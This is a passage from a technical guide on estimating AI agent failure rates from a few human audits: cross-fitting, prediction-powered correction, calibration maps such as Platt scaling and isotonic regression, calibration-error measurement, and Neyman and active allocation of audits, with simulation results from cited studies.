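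### Cross-fitting

Developers with few labels may use the same audits to train the predictor and then to correct it. Overfitting then makes the audited residuals smaller than those of the unaudited episodes they represent. In the extreme case, the predictor memorises all 1,000 audited outcomes, so every audited residual is zero. The correction and its calculated sampling error are then also zero, and the estimate uses the predictor's uncorrected outputs for the other 99,000 episodes.

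*Cross-fitting* avoids this without setting any labels aside for good. With five folds and the month's 1,000 audits, it works as follows.

1. Divide the audited episodes at random into five folds of 200, each with its share of routine and flagged episodes.
2. Fit a predictor on the 800 audits outside the first fold, and use it to score the 200 inside. Their residuals are honest, because this predictor has never seen their outcomes.
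3. Do the same for the other four folds. This gives five predictors and one residual for every audited episode.
4. Score all 100,000 episodes with each of the five predictors and average the five scores.
5. Add the weighted average of the 1,000 residuals to the average score.

Every choice that uses the labels has to be made inside step 2. Song and colleagues warn in particular against using the full set of labels, before it is divided, to preprocess the data or choose the model's settings.

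Lee and Kim measured the effect in a simulation. They generated 2,000 cases in which the outcome followed a wavy curve plus noise, revealed 200 of the outcomes, and estimated the average with a 95% confidence interval. They repeated this 10,000 times. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contained the true average.

| Method | Typical error | Average interval length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
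| 200 labels alone | 0.296 | 1.15 | 94.9% |
| Correction with reused labels | 0.141 | 0.43 | 87.1% |
| Correction with cross-fitting | 0.149 | 0.56 | 94.0% |

Reusing the labels did not noticeably bias the estimate, and its typical error was slightly smaller than with cross-fitting. However, the interval was too short, implying a standard error of 0.11 when the real one was 0.14. With 50 labels among 500 cases, coverage fell to 57.9% when labels were reused and was 91.7% with cross-fitting, so cross-fitting does not entirely make up for a very small sample.

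Cross-fitting also does not make a badly learned predictor useful. On a second, more jagged curve with 50 labels, the cross-fitted estimate had a typical error of 0.51, more than twice the 0.23 from the labels alone. Lee and Kim conclude that cross-fitting beat the labels alone in all their scenarios, but in their own results for this curve with 500 cases, cross-fitting had the larger error at every number of labels they tried. An operator with 65 failures among 1,000 audits is in a similar position, since each of the five predictors would learn from only about 52 failures. It seems better to train the predictor on outcomes from earlier months and keep the current audits for the correction. The predictor is then independent of which cases are drawn for audit, so cross-fitting is unnecessary.

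### When scores do harm

The correction removes bias at the cost of some noise, and with bad scores the noise can exceed what the audits would have had on their own. Song and colleagues derive the condition for equal audit probabilities and few labels. Scores reduce the variance if

Var(f) < 2 Cov(Y, f).

In other words, the slope of a line fitted to outcomes against scores has to be greater than one half. If one group of episodes scores ten points higher than another, its failure rate has to be more than five points higher. The best tuning factor equals this slope.

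The next table applies the rule to several predictors for a month with a 2% failure rate and, for simplicity, 1,000 audits with equal probabilities. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Predictor | Slope | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.443 | – |
| Scores of 0.5% and 8%, as in the example | 1.33 | 0.433 | 0.432 |
| The same scores times ten | 0.13 | 0.753 | 0.432 |
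| Yes-or-no alarm | 0.49 | 0.445 | 0.385 |
| Calibrated, explains half the variance | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

Multiplying the scores by ten doesn't change the ranking of episodes, but it makes the variance nearly three times what it would be without scores. *Direct domain estimation* says that a weak predictor brings the variance back towards that of Horvitz–Thompson, which is too optimistic for a predictor on the wrong scale. A tuning factor of 0.13 removes this increase completely.

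The alarm in the fourth row detects half of all failures and goes off falsely for 1% of successes. It is right about 98% of episodes, but using it without tuning is slightly worse than not using it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no judgments, the variance of the residuals is exactly the judge's error rate minus the square of its bias. Here the error rate is 1.98%, while the variance of the outcomes is 1.96%. When failures are rare, a judge can be highly accurate and still make as many mistakes as there are failures.

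With the best tuning factor, the same alarm replaces about 24% of the labels, because an alarm now counts as roughly a 50% chance of failure. A predictor that outputs probabilities can save more. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) replaced a language model's yes-or-no labels with its probabilities in a related correction method for regression. This saved a further 5.7% to 11.9% of the human judgments on one text dataset, but on another the saving ranged from about zero to 5.7%, depending on the model. A calibration map, covered in the next section, extends tuning from a single factor to the whole range of scores.

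The tuning factor λ has to be estimated from the same scarce labels, which adds variance. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive an exact threshold for normally distributed data. Tuning beats using the labels alone only if the correlation between scores and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.14 for 50 labels and 0.03 for 1,000. The scores in the example have a correlation of 0.21 with the outcomes, which would be enough in either case, but the rule is only a rough guide here because failures are far from normally distributed. The added variance is also small. If the scores are pure noise and the analyst estimates λ by cross-fitting, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 2/(n − 2), or about 4% with 50 labels.

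A larger danger is that the analyst won't notice. When the same labels determine both λ and the standard error, the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than the labels alone would, even if the real error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein-structure data with scores that correlated 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value 87% of the time. So the tuning factor guards against bad scores fairly well once there are a few hundred labels, but with a few dozen it can make the analyst overconfident even when the scores are good.

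### Labels saved in evaluating language models

The share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between scores and outcomes when the tuning factor is optimal, audit probabilities are equal and there are many more scores than labels. In the example, this is 0.21², or just under 5%, so about 954 corrected audits would be as precise as 1,000 uncorrected ones.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used this rule to measure savings in machine translation, where human ratings are expensive and dozens of automatic metrics exist. They used six datasets from the annual WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 translation systems. The average correlation between a metric and the human rating of a single system's output ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 across the datasets. Squaring these gives a saving of about 7% to 18% for a metric of average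 quality. To compare two systems, the metric has to predict the *difference* in their ratings, and there the average correlation was only 0.17 to 0.25, which gives a saving of 3% to 6%. The best metrics save more than these averages. Gao and colleagues also measured the savings directly by counting how many human ratings it took, with each metric, to detect a difference between systems with 80% probability, and the results agreed closely with the rule.

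Chatbots are not obviously easier to judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people in 68% of comparisons between chatbot responses. If people and the model each favour either side half the time, this implies a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%.

The correction is necessary even when it brings only modest savings, because relying on the scores alone can fail badly. Gao and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals using only scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model. The intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. After correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. Another way to correct a yes-or-no judge is to estimate its rates of false alarms and missed cases and adjust for them.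 *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* finds that correcting with residuals is often, though not always, more reliable than this adjustment for the same number of human labels.

An operator comparing policies may gain more from how the audit is designed than from the scores. Gao and colleagues found that, even with the help of metrics, rating two systems on different inputs instead of the same ones raised the variance of the estimated difference by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. If two policies can attempt the same tasks, auditing both attempts at each selected task is therefore likely to save more labels than an average metric does. The operator still has to estimate each policy's residuals separately, because the predictor may err differently on each.

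## Fitting a calibration map from few labels

The corrected estimate gives the right average, but training needs a reward for every episode, and 99% of episodes have no known residual. The simplest remedy is to add the estimated correction of 0.75 points to every score.

| | Routine | Flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Score | 0.5% | 8% | 1.25% |
| Score plus 0.75 points | 1.25% | 8.75% | 2% |
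| Remaining error, in points | +0.25 | −2.25 | 0 |

The average is now correct, but the score for every episode is wrong. The 90,000 routine scores overstate the month's failures by 225, and the 10,000 flagged scores understate them by 225. These errors cancel only for this mix of routine and flagged episodes. If next month had 20,000 flagged episodes with the same failure rates, the true overall rate would be 3%, but the shifted scores would average 2.75%.

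The shift has no effect on training, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change how episodes compare with one another. A flagged episode is ten percentage points more likely to fail than a routine one, but the gap between their scores is 7.5 points, with or without the shift. To correct the gap, the operator needs a calibration map that adjusts different scores by different amounts.

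### Shifts, lines and logistic curves

A constant shift has one parameter and assumes that the predictor errs by the same amount everywhere. Even this one parameter is uncertain. In the example month, its standard error is 0.44 points, more than half the size of the shift.

A *linear* map, a + b f, assumes that the failure rate rises in a straight line with the score. The operator fits its two parameters by least squares. In the example, the line has a slope of 1.33 and an intercept of 0.33 percentage points, so it turns a score of 0.5% into 1% and a score of 8% into 11%. With one month's audits, the standard error of the slope is about 0.19, so the line could easily be too steep or too flat. It can also produce impossible values, since a score of 80% would become 107%.

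*Platt scaling* avoids impossible values by fitting the line to log-odds:

log(g / (1 − g)) = a + b log(f / (1 − f)),

where g is the calibrated score. It also has two parameters, and it assumes that the relationship is straight on this scale. In the example, a is about 0.05 and b about 0.88. The map gives the same 1% and 11% as the line, but the two disagree elsewhere. The line turns a score of 50% into 67%, and Platt scaling turns it into 51%. The audits include no episodes with such scores, so this difference comes entirely from the assumed shape. With very few failures, Platt scaling can also break down. If every audited failure happens to score higher than every audited success, the best-fitting slope is infinite and the map jumps from 0 to 1.

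### Bins and isotonic steps

*Binning* divides the scores into intervals and replaces each score with the observed failure rate in its interval. It has one parameter per bin and assumes that the failure rate hardly varies within a bin. If a bin has a true failure rate of 2% and contains 100 equally weighted audits, there is a 13% chance that the audits find no failures. The map would then give every episode in the bin a failure probability of zero.

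*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares how many labels these maps need to bring the calibration error down to ε. The number grows as 1/ε² for a smooth curve of the right shape, and as B/ε² for B bins. The paper's method fits a curve and then replaces the curve's values in each bin with their average, which needs only about 1/ε² + B labels. The curve's values vary much less within a bin than outcomes of 0 and 1 do, so their average is more precise. On a standard set of small images, with 1,000 labels and 100 bins per class, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of ordinary binning.

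*Isotonic regression* sets the bins from the data. It fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error, so it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower failure rate. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function. For example, six audited episodes from a more detailed predictor, in order of score, might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The algorithm starts by setting each episode's value to its outcome.

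1. The third value, 0, is lower than the second, 1. Merge the two into a block with their average, 1/2.
2. The fourth value, 0, is lower than 1/2. Merge it into the block, whose average becomes 1/3.
3. The values are now 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. None is lower than the one before it, so the algorithm stops.

The number of steps is not fixed in advance and can be as large as the number of labels. With few labels, the fit is least reliable at the ends. Here a single success gives the lowest scores a failure probability of zero, and two failures give the highest scores a probability of one. Software usually assigns the nearest end value to scores outside the fitted range, as in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), so these probabilities also apply to more extreme scores. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured how often such overconfidence does harm on 15 datasets. By its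 criterion, the original scores were risky on 6 datasets, Platt-scaled scores on 3, and isotonic regression scores on 11.

Steps are also a disadvantage when the map supplies a reward, because all episodes on one step receive the same reward, so the reward does not steer training toward the safer ones.

### Audit weights in the fit

To fit a map for the whole month, the operator weights each audited episode's squared error and chooses the map g that minimises

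Σ A (Y − g(f))² / p.

For any fixed map, the expected value of this sum is the total squared error over all 100,000 episodes, by the same argument as for Horvitz–Thompson. Platt scaling uses the same weights with a different loss, −Y log g − (1 − Y) log(1 − g), and the pooling algorithm uses weighted averages when it merges values.

Without weights, the constant shift in the example would be 1.875 points instead of 0.75, because more than half of the audits are of flagged episodes. Bins and isotonic steps don't need weights if the audit probability depends only on the score and hardly varies within a bin or step. They need weights when the operator also uses other information to choose audits. Suppose a more detailed predictor gives 1,000 episodes a score of 4%. Of these, 900 are routine and fail 2% of the time, and 100 are flagged and fail 12% of the time, so the true rate is 3%. The audits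 would include about 4.5 of the routine episodes and 5.5 of the flagged ones, and their unweighted failure rate would average 7.5%.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found the same effect in a simulation where the labelled data had a different share of positive cases from the target population. Binning gave calibrated scores for the target only when it used weights. The paper also bounds the calibration error on the target by two terms, one for the error on the labelled data and one for errors in the weights. The term for errors in the weights is zero when the audit probabilities are recorded.

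Correct weights can still make a map unstable. Suppose that the two lowest-scoring of the six episodes were routine and the other four flagged.

| Score | Outcome | Equal weights | Audit weight | Weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 200 | 0% |
| 2% | 1 | 33% | 200 | 85% |
| 4% | 0 | 33% | 18 | 85% |
| 6% | 0 | 33% | 18 | 85% |
| 9% | 1 | 100% | 18 | 100% |
| 15% | 1 | 100% | 18 | 100% |

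The one routine failure raises the middle step from 33% to 85%. If that episode had succeeded, the step would be at zero. Larger samples have the same problem. If a step contains 50 flagged audits with 5 failures, its value is 10%. Adding one audit of a routine episode would change this to 26% if the episode failed and to 8% if it succeeded.

A rough measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. The usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the audit weight. It gives 22 for these 51 audits and 550 for the month's 1,000.

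### Calibrating before averaging

The operator can also calibrate the scores before averaging them, which changes the corrected estimate. Van der Laan and van der Laan analyse this for labels sampled with equal probability. If the map is fitted by least squares and can include a constant shift, the residuals on the labelled items average zero. The correction is then zero, so the average calibrated score is already the corrected estimate.

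With a linear map, this method is nearly the same as PPI++ (the corrected estimate with a tuning factor). Apart from a constant, the two estimates differ by the gap between the fitted slope and the tuning factor, multiplied by the gap between the average scores of the unlabelled and labelled cases. Both gaps shrink as labels accumulate, so their product soon becomes negligible next to the standard error. This near-equivalence holds only if the tuning factor can take any value. The official PPI++ software restricts it, and removing the restriction reduced the squared error in 29 of 30 test configurations.

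In large samples, an isotonic map gives a corrected estimate with variance at least as low as any other non-decreasing transformation of the score would give. If the true failure rate never falls as the score rises, this holds against transformations of any kind. Van der Laan and van der Laan call this *calibeating*, a term from forecasting for beating a forecast by recalibrating it.

The advantage over simpler maps was small in the simulations. With 400 labels and 6,400 unlabelled cases, the typical error was 0.0175 with raw scores and between 0.0164 and 0.0166 with linear, smooth monotone or isotonic calibration. Getting the scale roughly right mattered far more than the choice of map. In a benchmark where AI evaluators predict which chatbot answers people prefer, using the raw scores with 100 labels gave an average squared error about 300 times that of using the labels alone. Linear calibration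 reduced the error to 2.4% below that of the labels alone.

Calibration can also greatly improve individual scores. Platt scaling with 100 labels reduced the average squared error of one evaluator's scores for mathematics answers from 0.468 to 0.202, measured on other answers. The raw scores were worse than predicting 50% every time, which gives an error of 0.25.

Isotonic calibration is overconfident when the sample is very small. With 20 labels and 320 unlabelled cases, its 95% intervals contained the true average only 81% to 87% of the time, depending on how miscalibrated the scores were. Leave-one-out fitting, which is cross-fitting with a single label in each fold, raised this to between 91% and 93%, but the intervals were wider and the typical error of the estimate was larger.

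Uncertainty about the calibration map can account for most of an estimate's variance. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used a language model to score chatbot answers and a stronger model to supply the true labels. With 5% of the cases labeled, uncertainty about the isotonic map contributed about 90% of the variance. Intervals computed from raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while intervals that accounted for uncertainty from fitting the map contained it about 95% of the time.

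### Means, thresholds and constants

A map is calibrated only for the outcome used to fit it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compares workers' ratings of 4,501 AI responses with scores from 33 language-model judge setups. In a survey, the workers rated responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means acceptable without edits. They accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the share scored at least 7 by a judge ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across the setups.

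Isotonic maps fitted to the ratings removed almost all error in the average, leaving at most 0.003 rating points for the 32 judges with nearly complete data. Lyu and Thompson used cross-fitting, with all responses to a task in the same fold. The next table gives the errors in the acceptance share for these judges, in percentage points.

| Method | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Count raw scores of at least 7 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
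| Calibrate to the mean rating, then count scores of at least 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Calibrate to the probability of acceptance, then average | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Use the average acceptance rate for every response | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Calibrating to the mean does not recover the share of acceptable responses because averages vary less than individual ratings. If workers rate half of a group of similar responses 5 and the other half 8, the calibrated score for the whole group is 6.5. None of the responses then counts as acceptable, although half are. Similarly, no episode in the example month has a calibrated failure probability above 50%, yet 2,000 episodes fail. To estimate the number of failures, the operator should add up the probabilities instead of counting the episodes above 50%. To estimate how often a graded loss exceeds some limit, the operator has to fit the map to whether each loss exceeds that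 limit.

A constant that ignores the judge can also have a small average error, as the last row of the table shows, so a small average error doesn't show that the judge's scores carry information. A better test is whether calibrated scores predict held-out outcomes with a smaller squared error than a constant does. The best judge's scores reduced squared error by 8.5% relative to the constant. Some of the remaining error is probably due to disagreement among workers, since each response had only one rating.

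### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between an episode's score and the true failure rate of episodes with that score. With weighted audits, the operator can estimate it by sorting scores into bins and calculating

Σ (N_b / N) |Y_b − f_b|.

Here N_b is the number of episodes in bin b, audited or not, and N is the total for the month. Y_b and f_b are the weighted averages of the audited outcomes and scores in the bin. At the true failure rates, the predictor in the example has an error of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 points. Counting all audits equally would give 1.875 points. After the constant shift, the error is still 0.45 points, although the average score is right.

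With few labels this estimate is too high, because chance differences between Y_b and f_b count as errors in either direction and so don't cancel. If the scores were exactly 1% and 11%, the true calibration error would be zero, but the estimate from the month's audits would average 0.45 points. Splitting each group of audits into ten bins would raise that average to about 1.5 points.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and that bins with equal numbers of cases reduce it. The bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong map. Choosing by the standard measure, with 15 equally wide bins, gave the best of three calibration methods for only three of ten image classifiers. Choosing by a measure that increases the number of equally filled bins as long as the observed rates keep rising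 from bin to bin gave the best method for seven.

Another remedy is to subtract the part of the error that chance would produce. Kumar and colleagues recommend a formula from weather forecasting that does this for the squared error. From each bin's squared gap it subtracts

Y_b (1 − Y_b) / (n_b − 1),

where n_b is the number of labels in the bin. For flagged episodes, the squared gap would average 10.8 instead of the true 9 (three points squared), and the subtraction removes the extra 1.8. If audit weights differ within a bin, the term to subtract is Σ w² (Y − Y_b)² / (Σw)², summed over the bin's audits. The result can be slightly negative when the true error is small, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out.

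Using fewer bins reduces the upward bias but can hide real errors, because scores that are too high and too low may cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues measured an image classifier's calibration error as about 0.02 using 15 bins and at least twice that using finer bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias disappears with more data only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of labels. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of labels, which suggests about ten bins for 1,000 labels.

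As with the corrected estimate, this measurement needs either fresh labels or cross-fitting, because an isotonic map always has a measured error of zero on the labels used to fit it.

### Choosing a map by label count

With very few labels, any calibration map may increase error. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a two-parameter S-shaped curve with isotonic regression for calibrating scores of art critiques. The average error on held-out critiques was 0.454 without calibration. With 50 labels, it was 0.457 for the curve and 0.461 for isotonic regression, whose results also varied more from sample to sample. With 100 and 200 labels, both maps had lower error than the raw scores, and isotonic regression had the lower error of the two by less than 0.005. With 295 labels, the curve had the lower error by 0.003.

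More flexible maps need more labels to be worth using. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear map with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. The linear map was as good or better with 100 labels, but the network was better on every measure with 1,500. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression memorised its labels when the scores took few distinct values, and recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce.

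When failures are rare, these label counts are too optimistic, because the precision of a low failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures. With equal weights, a rate based on k failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, or 32% for ten failures. Even at this modest precision, which takes ten failures per step, the 65 failures in the example month would support at most six steps. The unequal weights reduce precision further, since only four or five of the failures are routine.

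An operator in this position seems to have enough labels for a two-parameter map at most, preferably Platt scaling because it cannot produce impossible values. With only a handful of failures, it is probably better to keep the previous map and use the new audits to correct the average. Isotonic regression becomes attractive with several hundred failures, if the operator also sets a minimum number of failures per step. With enough labels, the operator can use cross-validation to choose the map. Van der Laan and van der Laan tested a procedure that selects among raw scores and linear, smooth monotone and isotonic maps in this way, and it performed about as well as the best single method.

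Even a perfect map of the score leaves some errors in the rewards of individual episodes. In the group of 1,000 episodes with a score of 4%, the calibrated score is 3%, which is one point too high for the routine episodes and nine points too low for the flagged ones. The operator can reduce such errors by adding another feature to the map, as Landesberg and Narayan do with response length, but must then fit more parameters with the same labels. According to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), adding judges likewise helps only if there are enough labels both to fit the larger map and to check that it is better.

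## Choosing which episodes to audit

The number of audits limits the precision of both the corrected estimate and the calibration map, but the operator can also choose which episodes to audit. Auditing flagged episodes at eleven times the rate of routine ones, as in the example month, estimates the month's failures slightly less precisely than giving every episode the same chance of being audited.

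### Neyman allocation

The variance of the corrected estimate depends on the residuals, which the operator doesn't know before the audit. Let e be their typical size among episodes with the same record, √E[(Y − f)²]. The expected variance is then

Σ e²/p − Σ e²,

and only the first sum depends on the audit probabilities. The budget fixes their total, Σ p = n. Raising one episode's probability by a small amount d lowers the variance by about d e²/p². If e²/p² is larger for one episode than for another, the operator gains by shifting probability towards it. The variance is therefore lowest when e/p is the same for every episode, which gives

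p = n e / Σ e,

as long as no probability exceeds 1. The first sum then equals (Σ e)²/n. Statisticians call this rule *Neyman allocation*, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derive it for audits guided by a machine-learning predictor.

If the operator draws a fixed number of audits from each group in the example, the scores cancel and e is the standard deviation of the outcomes, √(q(1 − q)) for a failure rate q. It is 0.0995 for routine episodes and 0.3129 for flagged ones. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 8,955 and 3,129, so the best split of 1,000 audits is about 741 routine and 259 flagged. The standard error is then (8,955 + 3,129)/√1,000, or 382 failures, compared with 432 for equal probabilities (900 routine and 100 flagged audits) and 443 for the given design (450 and 550). Matching the best split's standard error would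 take about 1,280 audits with equal probabilities and 1,340 with the given design.

The given design raises audit probability too steeply with risk. When failures are rare, e is close to √q, so episodes that fail eleven times as often need only about three times the audit probability. Starting from the given design, one more routine audit would reduce the variance twelve times as much as one more flagged audit. If the operator shifted even more audits to flagged episodes, with 900 flagged and 100 routine, the standard error would be 902 failures, more than twice what equal audit probabilities would give. The split doesn't have to be exact, since the standard error stays within 5% of the minimum with anywhere from 600 to 850 routine audits.

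The possible gain over even auditing depends on how much e varies. With equal probabilities, the first sum is (1 + c²) times its minimum, where c is the standard deviation of e across episodes divided by its mean. This factor is 1.28 in the example, but it would be close to 1, leaving almost nothing to gain, if all kinds of episode had similar residuals.

### A floor under the probabilities

The rule gives an episode almost no chance of an audit if its predicted residual is close to zero, and that prediction may be wrong. Suppose the operator audits each of 10,000 episodes with probability 0.01%, and ten of them fail. Those ten failures add about 100,000 to the variance, more than two-thirds of the whole month's variance under the best split. A minimum probability of 0.2% reduces this to about 5,000 and requires only 19 more audits.

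Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, build the floor into the rule:

p = min{1, max{floor, k e}},

where the operator adjusts k until the expected number of audits meets the budget. Zrnic and Candès instead use the mixing with equal probabilities described earlier. If both rules count half, no episode in the example can have an audit probability below 0.5%, or an audit weight above 200.

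### Estimating the size of the residuals

If the scores are calibrated, the operator can calculate e as √(f(1 − f)). The scores in the example are not calibrated, but the formula still gives 701 routine and 299 flagged audits, with a standard error of 384 failures, almost the minimum. The predictor understates the routine failure rate by half, but taking the square root makes that error smaller.

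Other measures of uncertainty can do badly when failures are rare. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use twice the smaller of f and 1 − f, which for rare failures is proportional to f instead of its square root. In the example, this would give 360 routine and 640 flagged audits and a standard error of 488, clearly worse than even auditing. For numerical outcomes, they train a second model to predict the absolute residual. In the example, even a perfect model of this kind would give 437 routine and 563 flagged audits, almost the given design. The model should instead predict the squared residual, and the operator should then take the square root of the prediction. Averaging the audit probabilities with equal ones changes the split of 360 and 640 to 630 and 370 and lowers the standard error from 488 to 392.

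The operator can also estimate e from a *pilot wave*, a first round of audits whose results determine the audit probabilities for the second. But a small pilot may contain no failures. If the operator draws 200 audits evenly in the example, there is a 16% chance that none of the 180 routine episodes fails. The estimated e for routine episodes would then be zero, and without a floor the second wave would include none of them, though they make up 90% of the month's episodes.

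Economists have studied the same problem in experiments, where they use a pilot to decide how many people to assign to each treatment. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that Neyman allocation can do worse than equal-sized groups if the groups have similar variances or the outcomes have heavy tails. Rare failures are an extreme case of heavy tails. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) simulates nine designs based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30 people, treating the pilot's variances as exact gave an infinite average variance in six of the nine designs, because it assigned nobody in the main experiment to a group whose pilot outcomes were all the same. Ignoring the pilot gave a variance at most 5.6% above the ideal.

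Yamin proposes a compromise that applies Neyman's formula to the midpoint of a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation. The allocation then stays near the default until the pilot provides real evidence. In a design with several strata and a pilot of 500, the compromise achieved 47% of the possible gain, compared with 31% for the pilot's raw estimates. Yamin suggests a rough pilot size of n to the power 2/3, or 100 of 1,000 observations. In the example month, 100 evenly drawn audits would find about two failures, so the operator would also need other information.

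### Using only past outcomes

The probability of auditing an episode may depend on anything the operator knew before the draw, including the episode's score and the outcomes of earlier audits. Each weighted residual still has the right expected value given that information, so the corrected estimate remains unbiased.

An estimate can be biased when the outcomes of a draw affect how much weight that draw gets. Suppose the operator audits 450 routine episodes, audits another 450 only if the first batch contains more than five failures, and then takes the plain average of all the audits. A high first result gets averaged with a second batch, but a low one is left as it is, so the estimate is too low on average. It would understate the 900 routine failures by about 76.

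Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, give weights that avoid this bias. Let p₁ be an episode's audit probability in the first wave and p₂ its probability in the second, which may depend on the first wave's outcomes. An episode first audited in the second wave gets the weight

1 / [(1 − p₁) p₂].

Each wave then gives a separate estimate of the average, and the operator combines the two using weights fixed beforehand. The second wave must therefore be carried out regardless of the first wave's results.

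When outcomes take 90 days, auditing one month's episodes in two waves would take half a year. Using audits from earlier months as the pilot is usually more practical. Those audits cover older policies, so the residual sizes estimated from them may be somewhat wrong. Such errors make the new estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the weights come from the probabilities the operator actually used to choose episodes.

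### Active and robust sampling

*Active statistical inference*, by Zrnic and Candès, chooses audits by estimated uncertainty and combines them with the corrected estimate. They tested the method on datasets with known labels, comparing it with even sampling that used the same predictions. For a confidence interval of the same width, it needed about 25% fewer labels to estimate the approval rate of presidential candidates' messaging in a post-election survey, 20% to 25% fewer for a comparison of protein structures, and over 60% fewer to estimate the relationship between age and income in census data.

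The survey result is the best guide to what an operator might save when estimating a failure rate, because the survey also estimated a simple average. It is also close to the 22% that the best split saves over even auditing in the example. The census analysis had more room for improvement because it estimated a regression coefficient, and the best sampling rule for a coefficient also favours people whose data strongly influence it.

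These savings require a reasonable predictor. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people, active sampling did worse than even sampling. When they updated the model after every 100 responses, active sampling needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than even sampling. But they kept the original model for even sampling, so part of this saving came from better predictions.

Later tests of the updating version were less favourable. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, ran the public code on the same survey and found that purely even sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default rule, which is half uncertainty-based and half even. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, even sampling gave comparable and often narrower intervals. The method in Wu's *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) lets the operator choose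 the next case to label from all those remaining, instead of deciding on each case in a fixed order. It was more efficient than sequential active inference in most settings across eight datasets, but comparisons with even sampling showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes hurt.

*Robust sampling* adjusts how strongly the audit probabilities depend on the uncertainty scores. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, start with probabilities u based on uncertainty and move them towards equal ones. Their preferred path makes the audit probability p proportional to u raised to the power 1 − r, so r = 0 keeps the original rule and r = 1 gives every episode the same probability. In the example, applying r = 1/2 to the rule proportional to f makes p proportional to √f, which is nearly the Neyman rule, and reduces the standard error from 488 to 384 failures.

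The method first collects some labels to estimate the squared residuals. It then picks the r with the lowest worst-case variance, allowing for any errors in those estimates up to a total size set by cross-validation. If the first labels are few and the estimates poor, this limit is large and the result is close to even sampling.

In one simulation, the uncertainty scores were too low for some cases and too high for others. With 1,400 labels, active sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213 and robust sampling had 1,491. Li and colleagues also tested the method on the survey, on census data and on three text-labelling tasks where GPT-4o reported its own confidence. Active sampling often did badly on the text tasks because overconfident answers received tiny sampling probabilities. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative. Its theoretical guarantee holds only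 for large samples and good estimates of the residuals, so an operator with a handful of failures can't rely on it.

Ameur and colleagues simulated how quickly a two-wave audit approaches the best allocation. They used a random pilot wave to estimate the residual sizes, then applied the Neyman rule with a floor in the second wave. They repeated the simulation 500 times at each of three sizes. Auditing evenly gave 7.7% more variance than the ideal rule. The learned rule gave 7.6% more with 20,000 episodes, 3.8% more with 100,000 (the size of the example month) and 1.8% more with 500,000.

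Their results also suggest that running random audits matters much more than allocating them well. On a partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents, the corrected estimate of an agent's success rate had an average error of 0.023 when audits were spread evenly and 0.021 when they were allocated by uncertainty. Correcting an automatic judge with error rates measured on other episodes gave an average error of 0.168.

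### Audits that change the reward

In the training experiments of Wang and colleagues, audits also supplied part of the reward. Unaudited responses received their predicted reward. If a response was audited, it received its true reward, as measured by two stronger reward models, minus a penalty if the predicted reward exceeded it by more than a set tolerance. The win rate below is how often language-model judges preferred the trained model's answers to the ones it gave before training.

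| Audits | Fine per unit of excess | Share audited | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 66.6% |
| Random | 50 | 2% | 67.2% |
| Random | 20 | 5% | 70.9% |
| Random | 5 | 20% | 71.4% |
| Random | No fine | 5% | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% |
| Every response | No fine | 100% | 75.7% |

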